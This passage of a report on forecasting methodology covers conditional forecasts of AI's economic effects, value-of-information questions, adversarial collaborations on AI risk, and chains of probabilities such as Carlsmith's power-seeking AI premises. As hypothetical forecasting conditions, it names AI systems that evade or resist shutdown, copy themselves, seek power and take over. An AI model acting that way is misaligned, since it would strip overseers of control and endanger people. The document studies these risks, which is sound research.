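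Respondents used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 from the institute's panel. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it, so respondents forecasting growth under rapid progress had to allow for laws and habits that could delay adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. All respondents then forecast growth and other quantities, both unconditionally and under each scenario. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth, averaged over five years.

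| | 2030, no condition | 2030, if rapid | 2050, no condition | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their unconditional forecast was for ordinary growth of 2.5% because they think even rapid progress would add less than a percentage point by 2030. On its own, the 2.5% could be misread as doubt that AI will advance much. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey lists their reasons for expecting such a small effect: earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population slows growth regardless of AI.

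Annual growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050. Under rapid progress, economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of US wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. They expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%. They are much less sure about these figures than about their unconditional forecasts. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%.

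The conditional forecasts may also be steadier than the scenario probabilities. The median economist on the institute's panel thought rapid progress twice as likely as the median economist in this survey did. But their 2030 growth forecasts under rapid progress were close, at 3.0% on the panel and 3.3% in this survey.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A procedure called variance decomposition can show how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Imagine picking an economist at random, picking a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, and then picking a growth rate from their forecast for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a spread of growth rates. Karger and colleagues split the variance of that spread (the average squared distance from its mean) into parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one,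 because they had asked for ranges only for rapid progress and for the overall forecast. These are the shares for the economists' 2030 forecasts:

| Source of uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about average growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences in average growth between the scenarios | 5.2% |

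If the economists learned today which scenario would happen, the variance would fall by only 5.2% on average. If they also came to agree on the average growth in that scenario, a further 16.1% would disappear. The other 78.7% would remain, because each economist is unsure about growth even within a given scenario. Under rapid progress, for example, the median economist's 80% range for 2030 runs from 1.2% to 5.5%.

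The same method gives the opposite result for forecasters A and B, for whom differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Their average growth rates for the two scenarios are more than five percentage points apart, and each forecaster's standard deviation within a scenario is less than one point. In the real survey, the scenarios differ by roughly one point, and the economists' combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

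The 5.2% includes the economists' uncertainty about the scenario and their disagreement about how likely each scenario is. For economists and AI experts together, disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounts for 0.4% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 15.5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about AI's effects on the economy, and not, as Cunningham had argued in 2025, about how fast AI will advance.

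That conclusion is stronger for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next two decades open. One expert may expect rapid progress to continue until 2050, while another expects it to stall in 2031. They disagree about AI, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. Among AI experts, the share attributed to disagreement within a scenario rises from 14% for 2030 to 31% for 2050, and some of that increase could reflect different views of AI after 2030. A second condition, on what AI can do in 2045, would help separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics.

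Even for 2030, combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about pace, because an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as forecasting the same scenario. Differences within that combined scenario make up 10.5 of the 16.1 percentage points. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year in this calculation, which shrinks the differences between people who expect explosive growth and everyone else.

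### Which conditions are worth asking about

Most possible conditions would hardly change anyone's forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find the exceptions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They also said what the new probability would be if the event happened. Assuming that it had, they repeated the exercise for a later date, and then usually once more.

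The researchers built a conditional tree, a simple network of events in which each link shows how much one event changes the probability of the next. They turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. One question resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election.

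Eight superforecasters then answered the questions, so that the researchers could calculate each one's value of information, or how much its answer is likely to change a forecast. Let U be the outcome of interest, here extinction, and C the event in the question. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability q has moved from an old one p:

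D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If q is the right probability, D is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster can expect from switching from p to q. The formula weights the improvement from each answer by how likely that answer is. A consistent forecaster expects the rises and falls in probability to cancel, so a simple average of the changes wouldn't work.

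Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and considers two questions, one about a plausible warning sign and the other about a dramatic event that would almost settle whether the catastrophe will happen.

| | Warning sign | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 5% | 9.2% |
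| Value of information | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Share of the maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

For the warning sign, D is 0.1537 if it happens and 0.0167 if it doesn't, so the value is 0.2 × 0.1537 + 0.8 × 0.0167 = 0.044. For someone who starts at 10%, the maximum is 0.325, the value of learning whether the catastrophe itself will happen. The dramatic event would change the forecast far more if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, so its value is less than half that of the warning sign. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events anyway, and thought their interview technique might have encouraged this.

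The share of the maximum allows comparisons between forecasters who start from different probabilities. A forecaster who starts at 1% has a maximum of only 0.056, because they have much less to learn than one who starts at 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

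The nine-fold figure rests on the judgments of only eight people, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. They had to estimate small probabilities over long periods, sometimes in a minute or less. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction. A stricter test would compare the interview questions with questions a researcher wrote for the same purpose without interviewing anyone.

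Even the best questions would resolve little of the uncertainty. The top question, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. Such an event would be so close to the final outcome that it would give very late warning. The question about frozen assets and blocked voters came second with 3.6%. No question from the websites reached 0.3%.

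### A disagreement that 2030 may not settle

The 22-person project cited earlier in support of writing probabilities down also used value of information to look for the source of a disagreement about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

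Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

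The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would resolve by 2030, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

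The small effect is a real finding. For the events the groups considered, they disagreed mostly about what would follow and much less about what would happen by 2030. A single question could have ended even a disagreement this large. Suppose both groups gave catastrophe a 40% chance if an AI system could evade shutdown by 2030 and no chance if it couldn't, but the concerned group gave the condition a 50% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.3%. Their overall forecasts would be 20% and 0.12%, as in the study, and learning in 2030 whether the condition had been met would end the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project suggests that the small effect is to be expected, because people who disagree a lot would already disagree less if a single question could bring them together, but this example shows that doesn't follow.

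Other questions, or combinations of questions, might do better. The researchers didn't ask how participants would react if two or three surprising events all happened, and the effects of separate questions can't simply be added, because an AI system that can evade shutdown can probably do other alarming things too.

The sceptics' starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise their probability to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic can still find a question informative by their own standards. For example, suppose a sceptic starts at 1%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise their estimate to 3.4%, while its absence would lower it to 0.4%. A question about that event is worth about 9% of the maximum.

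The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, but they covered more outcomes as well as more time. The added outcomes included the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, so the longer period can't fully explain why the forecasts were closer. There is separate evidence that timing matters, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. There is also evidence that the choice of outcome matters, because the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32% when they were asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100.

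### When the condition comes true early

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published conditional forecasts of biological risk from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance to a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts didn't expect AI to do that before 2030, but tests showed that a model had already reached this level in early 2025.

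If an expert meant the 0.3% as an overall forecast, it was consistent with at most a 20% chance of the condition, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the condition came true, the expert's overall forecast should have risen about fivefold. The expert could reasonably object that a model that passes the test in 2025 is less dangerous than the one they had imagined for 2030, after five more years of progress in everything else. But then their worry also depended on that other progress, and the question should have described it.

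When the experts assumed that AI developers added safeguards and governments made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, their median forecast of the risk fell to 0.4%. Officials can use that figure only if it reflects what the measures would do, which a conditional probability doesn't always do.

### Conditions and causes

A conditional question asks what the expert would believe after learning that something had happened. The answer can be very different from what the expert would expect if someone made it happen. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon look dangerous, and that governments will probably regulate it strictly if it does.

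| | AI looks dangerous (20%) | It doesn't (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of strict regulation | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with regulation | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 40% | 2% |

Regulation halves the risk in both columns. But governments mostly regulate when the danger is already high, so the expert's probability of catastrophe is about 14% if governments regulate and 3% if they don't. An official who read these answers as the effect of regulation would wrongly conclude that it makes catastrophe nearly five times as likely.

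In the adversarial collaboration, for example, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because group members would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Paying those people to announce a new opinion would provide no evidence about AI.

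An event can serve as an early warning without causing the outcome, so McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. But questions meant to help choose between policies have to be about the policies' effects. Karger and colleagues therefore asked how much each of six policies would change growth and labour force participation if the government adopted it alone. Under rapid progress, economists expected a retraining programme to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. They gave the programme only a 10% chance of adoption. If Karger and colleagues had instead asked for a forecast of participation given that Congress had passed the programme, some economists might have reasoned that Congress would act only after millions had lost their jobs, and given a lower figure than they would have without the programme.

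An elicitor can make the intended meaning clear with wording such as "Suppose the government adopts this rule next year for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI looks." When reading the results, it also matters that a conditional forecast can include changes the condition doesn't cause. Economists expect labour force participation to fall to 55% under rapid progress, but they attribute only about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to some 10 million jobs. Much of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages.

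### Conditions the expert doesn't believe

An expert who gives rapid progress a 1% chance has to describe a world in which they turned out to be badly wrong. Their answer is also very sensitive to small errors. A 0.2% chance of rapid progress and mass unemployment happening together implies a 20% chance of mass unemployment given rapid progress. A 0.4% chance implies 40%, and few people can tell 0.2% from 0.4% by introspection. An elicitor will probably never get to score the answer, because the condition is 99% likely to fail.

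People at the other extreme have the same difficulty. Someone who is sure that powerful AI would kill everyone before it could double the world economy must set that belief aside to answer a question about life after the doubling. It helps to ask such experts what they would have to be wrong about for the condition to come true, because two sceptics may imagine different mistakes and so give different forecasts. Reporting the conditional forecasts separately for people who find the condition fairly likely would show whether the sceptics' answers change the result.

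### Detailed scenarios

As in the Linda experiment, added detail can make a condition seem more probable than it is. The rapid scenario covers research, software, novels, business and robots, and hardly anyone would expect all of it to come true exactly as written. Respondents therefore estimated the chance that a panel would choose it as the best match. That solves the problem for the probability, but economists may still interpret the scenario differently when they forecast growth. One may assume the world described, with robots in every factory, while another may assume any world closer to "rapid" than to "moderate", perhaps one with excellent software but clumsy robots.

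Short conditions leave more details for participants to fill in, and they may fill them in differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a concerned participant who reads that an AI system resisted shutdown may picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture an incident that barely meets the criteria. The two then estimate the probability of catastrophe given different events. An elicitor could ask both to describe a typical case before they answer, and rewrite the condition if the descriptions don't match.

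### Overall forecasts that stay put

Thinking through a condition can change an expert's mind about the overall forecast, but the expert may not go back and revise it. Forecaster A, for example, might have written down 2.5% growth before considering any scenarios, then given answers that imply 4.4%. The later figure isn't necessarily better, because the rapid scenario may have influenced A too much. The economic survey asked for both overall and conditional forecasts, so its organisers could find such conflicts and contact the forecasters involved.

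In the adversarial collaboration, participants gave the probability of catastrophe if an event happened but not if it didn't. The researchers calculated the missing number from the rule of total probability:

P(U given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)] / P(not C)

Calculating the probability of a catastrophe without the event from an expert's other three answers saves a question, but it makes the answers appear consistent unless the result is impossible. For example, if a sceptic gives 1% for a catastrophe overall, 20% for the event and 10% for a catastrophe if the event happens, the calculated probability of a catastrophe if it doesn't happen is −1.25%.

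An outdated overall forecast causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose a participant's overall forecast is 25% in April and falls to 20% in May. In May they also consider an event with a 20% chance and judge it irrelevant, so their forecast if it happens is also 20%. If the April figure is used as the overall forecast, the formula gives about 26% if the event doesn't happen, which makes an irrelevant question look informative. To prevent this, the Forecasting Research Institute lists an overall probability beside every conditional one in *adversarial-collab*, the project's data repository, and notes that some participants' overall figures changed from question to question. One sceptic's entry, for example, shows 3% overall and 3% if, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks relied on AI and a cybersecurity breach killed or injured at least a hundred people.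 That question's value of information for this sceptic is therefore zero.

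## Splitting a risk into a chain of steps

Splitting a risk into a chain of steps suits people who can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is but have views on what would have to go wrong first. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these estimates gives an overall probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) built a well-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy. The chain concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. The table calls these systems "powerful agents". Every step in the chain has to happen by 2070.

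| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
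| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Low answers at every step gave a product of about 1%, and high answers gave about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Small changes across the steps would be enough, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and raising the sixth to 100% gives 12.7%.

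A chain makes it easy to replace one number. Someone who now regards the first step as certain can change 65% to 100% and get 7.9%. But the later answers depend on the first one, so they might change too. If powerful agents arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to learn to control them, and the agents will have more time to cause a catastrophe before the deadline.

### How caution multiplies

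The table shows the product when an expert gives the same probability at every step.

| Probability at each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Two experts who give 60% and 80% for every step would probably both describe each step as likely, yet their totals over six steps are about 5% and 26%. An expert who gives 90% every time ends up with a total of about 53%. To reach a total of 77%, an expert has to average about 96% per step, and many people would regard such answers as overconfident.

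### The same chain with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Good Judgment, a company that organizes forecasts by superforecasters, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, who first answered alone in September 2022. It then let them discuss the questions as a team, added other superforecasters, and collected final forecasts in May 2023. The table shows the probabilities from five of the outside reviewers and the superforecasters' final medians.

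| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
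| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's overall answers differ by a factor of about three million, and the chain shows why. Thorstad thinks it very unlikely that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and very unlikely that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a loss of all human power. With Carlsmith's 40% at both steps, Thorstad's overall probability would have been 0.7%.

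The superforecasters' probabilities for the steps are also more informative than their total. They gave the first three steps together a probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but gave the last three only 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous agents, but were far more confident that people would contain them. The totals alone, 1% against Carlsmith's 5%, might have suggested that the superforecasters doubted such agents would be built.

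Part of the gap comes from the sixth step, whether a world run by AI would be a bad one. The forecasters said 40% and Carlsmith said 95%. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a question of ethics, and skill at forecasting elections doesn't help much in answering it. An elicitor can end the chain at the last observable step and ask about values separately.

### Comparing the product with a direct answer

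Testing whether the chain itself changes the total requires both a product and a direct estimate from the same person. The reviewers could give an overall probability that differed from their product. Of the nine outside reviewers who gave a number for every step, eight gave an overall probability within one percentage point of the product. Those eight had probably just multiplied, so we can't infer from their totals what they would have said if asked directly.

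Kokotajlo was the exception, with an overall estimate of 65% and step probabilities that multiplied to 44%. Both figures can be right, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. In that case, nearly a third of the risk in Kokotajlo's overall estimate came from outside the chain.

Most superforecasters' overall answers also matched their products when they worked alone. Four clearly didn't, and three of those were higher than the product. The largest gaps were between an overall answer of 5% and a product of 0.007% for one superforecaster, and between 15% and 0.4% for another. Both gave the same number overall as they gave for step five, so they may have misread the question and repeated a conditional probability where the form asked for an unconditional one.

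The group medians don't show whether individual forecasters were consistent. In September 2022, the product of the superforecasters' medians for each step was 0.9%, higher than their median overall answer of 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the median overall answer had risen to 1%, so the product was now lower. This kind of reversal can easily happen when the median at each step comes from a different person.

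### Samotsvety's shorter route

The forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members have strong records on other questions, used fewer steps. Eleven of them answered five questions about AI in 2022. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

| Question | Group forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
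| Transformative AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 81% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10% to 70% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI exists by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% |

The second and third rows are nearly a conditional and an unconditional version of one question, because the group's definition of AGI required it to transform the economy. If the two events are the same, dividing 73% by 81% gives a 90% chance that no other catastrophe prevents the event. Nobody asked the forecasters about the implied 10% chance that one does, and some might not accept it.

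The last row can be compared with the first. The group gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but it should lie between the 32% for the next 20 years and the 73% for 2100. Multiplying those two figures by the 38% gives a range of 12% to 28% for AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe, which includes the direct answer of 25%. This is a weak test, because the 38% has no deadline and includes catastrophes that people cause with AI, while the 25% covers only a takeover by 2100.

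The shorter chain alone can't be credited with the gap between Samotsvety's 25% and Carlsmith's 5%, because Samotsvety's deadline was thirty years later and the estimates came from different people. Most Samotsvety members had, however, read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section. Good Judgment's superforecasters also answered a single conditional question about AGI arriving by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that loss of control would then lead to extinction or something comparably bad by 2200, while Samotsvety gave 38% to a somewhat broader outcome. Neither group used a chain for this question, so most of the difference must come from who answered. Six of Samotsvety's 11 forecasters had been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and the other five gave 23%.

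### The multiple-stage objection

Several critics think that chains lower the overall probability whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, prompted by a forecast from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to pass six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance of the nomination, but betting markets gave him about 75%.

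Yudkowsky sees three faults in such estimates. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough to reflect that the earlier steps have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can get a low overall probability by listing more steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds an example of the second fault from the same election. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the party convention, unnecessary.

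Trump's win alone is weak evidence about the 2% estimate, but the gap between 25% and 75% is stronger. A candidate who has survived four hard tests is probably stronger than he looked, and Silver did not allow for this in his later numbers.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will be careless with it, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if they are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely. But each step that happens is a sign of carelessness, so the next one becomes more likely.

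| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the earlier steps | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Assuming the earlier steps happened | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 27% |

For example, after the first step the chance of carelessness rises from 50% to 75%, so the second step has a probability of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. An expert who understands the product rule can still write 60% six times, because it is hard to imagine being surprised five times in a row and work out what that would mean.

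Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to look reasonably uncertain, they will answer about 50% at each of n steps, so the product will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two and worried that the format had produced most of the result.

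Soares also tried both versions. The three-step chain gave 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%. The six-step chain gave 85% × 100% × 90% × 95% × 95% × 100%, or 69%, which was lower, as Soares had guessed. The drop looks like a real format effect. Because Soares was certain that the incentives would exist, the question about the difficulty of building safe agents was the same in both versions, yet Soares answered 95% in the three-step version and 90% in the six-step version. Still, this is one person answering quickly, with a prediction already in mind.

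In Carlsmith's own three-step version, however, the answers of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from six steps. If the number of steps had determined the total, three steps should have given a much higher one. But Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent and admits to being used to the longer one. They still aren't quite consistent. The three-step version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every catastrophe in the six-step version and perhaps a few more, and its probability should be at least as high. Rounding probably explains the difference, since 25% instead of 20% at the last step would have given 5.7%.

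A proper test would assign experts at random to three steps, six steps or a direct question about exactly the same event.

### What defenders of chains reply

Carlsmith's main reply is that some outcomes do need many things to go wrong, and asking directly for a total can hide how many. For example, the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is tiny, and splitting it up shows why. If one underlying cause links several steps, Carlsmith would make that cause its own step. In the six-step example above, the elicitor would first ask how likely carelessness is, then ask for the probability of each step in a careless world and again in a careful one. This gives 27% without requiring anyone to imagine a series of surprises.

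Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended a chain of probabilities that Yudkowsky had ridiculed, which estimated the chance that a person frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw no realistic alternative route to revival. But Kaufman accepted that it is hard to adjust fully for several imagined successes, and that moderate chances of failure can add up. In a first version, the entries for "other" problems together implied a 75% chance of failure, which Kaufman later reduced. Kaufman also argued that the method has a good record in business, where companies estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each stage. That is a much easier case, because a company can measure every stage on thousands of customers.

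A more recent exchange concerned a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gave a 90% chance that superintelligent AI would exist at some point, a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods would then fail too, a 40% chance that nobody would shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the objection and replied that each number assumed the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

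Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that someone can intend to condition on earlier steps and still not do it well enough. Harms also listed routes that the chain leaves out, including the deliberate misuse of AI, to which the blogger had separately given 8%. A reader who took 2.6% as the blogger's estimate of the risk from every kind of AI catastrophe would therefore miss the largest part of that risk.

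Carlsmith agrees that a chain gives only a lower limit if other routes exist. For instance, someone might build powerful agents out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland estimated a 30% probability for the chain and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

The size of that allowance matters, and Soares proposed checking it by writing a chain for survival as well. Survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. A cautious person could give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offered the numbers only as an illustration.) Carlsmith's own "positive" version can't serve as this check, because it restates the same chain with every probability subtracted from 100%. Carlsmith correctly replied that humanity might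 also survive without all three conditions, so 22.5% is also a lower limit. Someone who accepted both chains would have learned only that the risk lies between 5% and 77.5%. For most experts, that range would describe what their steps had established more accurately than either product alone.

### Alternative routes push the total up

Splitting a risk doesn't always lower its estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that an event seems more likely when its parts are named and less likely when its alternatives are named.

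Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found this effect among doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis. Half the doctors saw a list of two named conditions and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more conditions added. Those three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%.

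The effect is larger when nobody has to make the answers add up. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each doctor for the probability of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
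| Total | 164% |

For the same reason, an elicitor could get far too high a total by asking separate groups of experts about AI catastrophe through engineered disease, through cyberattack, through war and through a takeover, and then adding their answers.

The direction of the bias depends on how the steps combine. If an outcome needs every step, the elicitor multiplies the probabilities, so an expert's reluctance to say 99% lowers the combined probability. If any one of several routes is enough, the elicitor adds the probabilities and subtracts any overlap, so reluctance to say 0.1% raises the combined probability. For example, if an expert never goes above 90% or below 1%, six required steps that should each get 99% combine to 53% instead of 94%, and twenty independent routes that should each get 0.1% combine to 18% instead of 2%.

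The same question can often be split into steps required for catastrophe or steps required for survival. Harms pointed out that if someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%, because survival requires getting through every year and a catastrophe could happen in any of them. A long chain can therefore make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one the question writer chose to split. When a chain gives a small probability of catastrophe, it helps to compare it with the result of a similar chain for survival.

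Naming examples doesn't always raise a probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples of a category had no effect, while unusual ones lowered the probability. In a similar experiment, students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from "a natural cause". The unusual examples apparently made them think of other unusual causes and overlook common ones such as heart disease. A list of AI risks that opens with an unusual example could lower the total probability in the same way.

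### When splitting helps accuracy

These biases don't show whether a split estimate is closer to the truth than a direct one. The heart attack study provides better evidence, because hospitals have records of what happened to such patients. The doctors' average estimate for each of the four outcomes was higher than the published frequency. This is evidence against asking different people about isolated routes, but not against asking one person to fill in a full list that adds up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence.

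When the product of the step probabilities is lower than a direct estimate, the direct estimate may be too high. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) attributes the Linda result to people judging a combination of events by how well it fits their picture of the situation. A vivid story of an AI takeover can seem more probable than its least likely step. Estimating the steps one at a time makes that mistake easier to notice.

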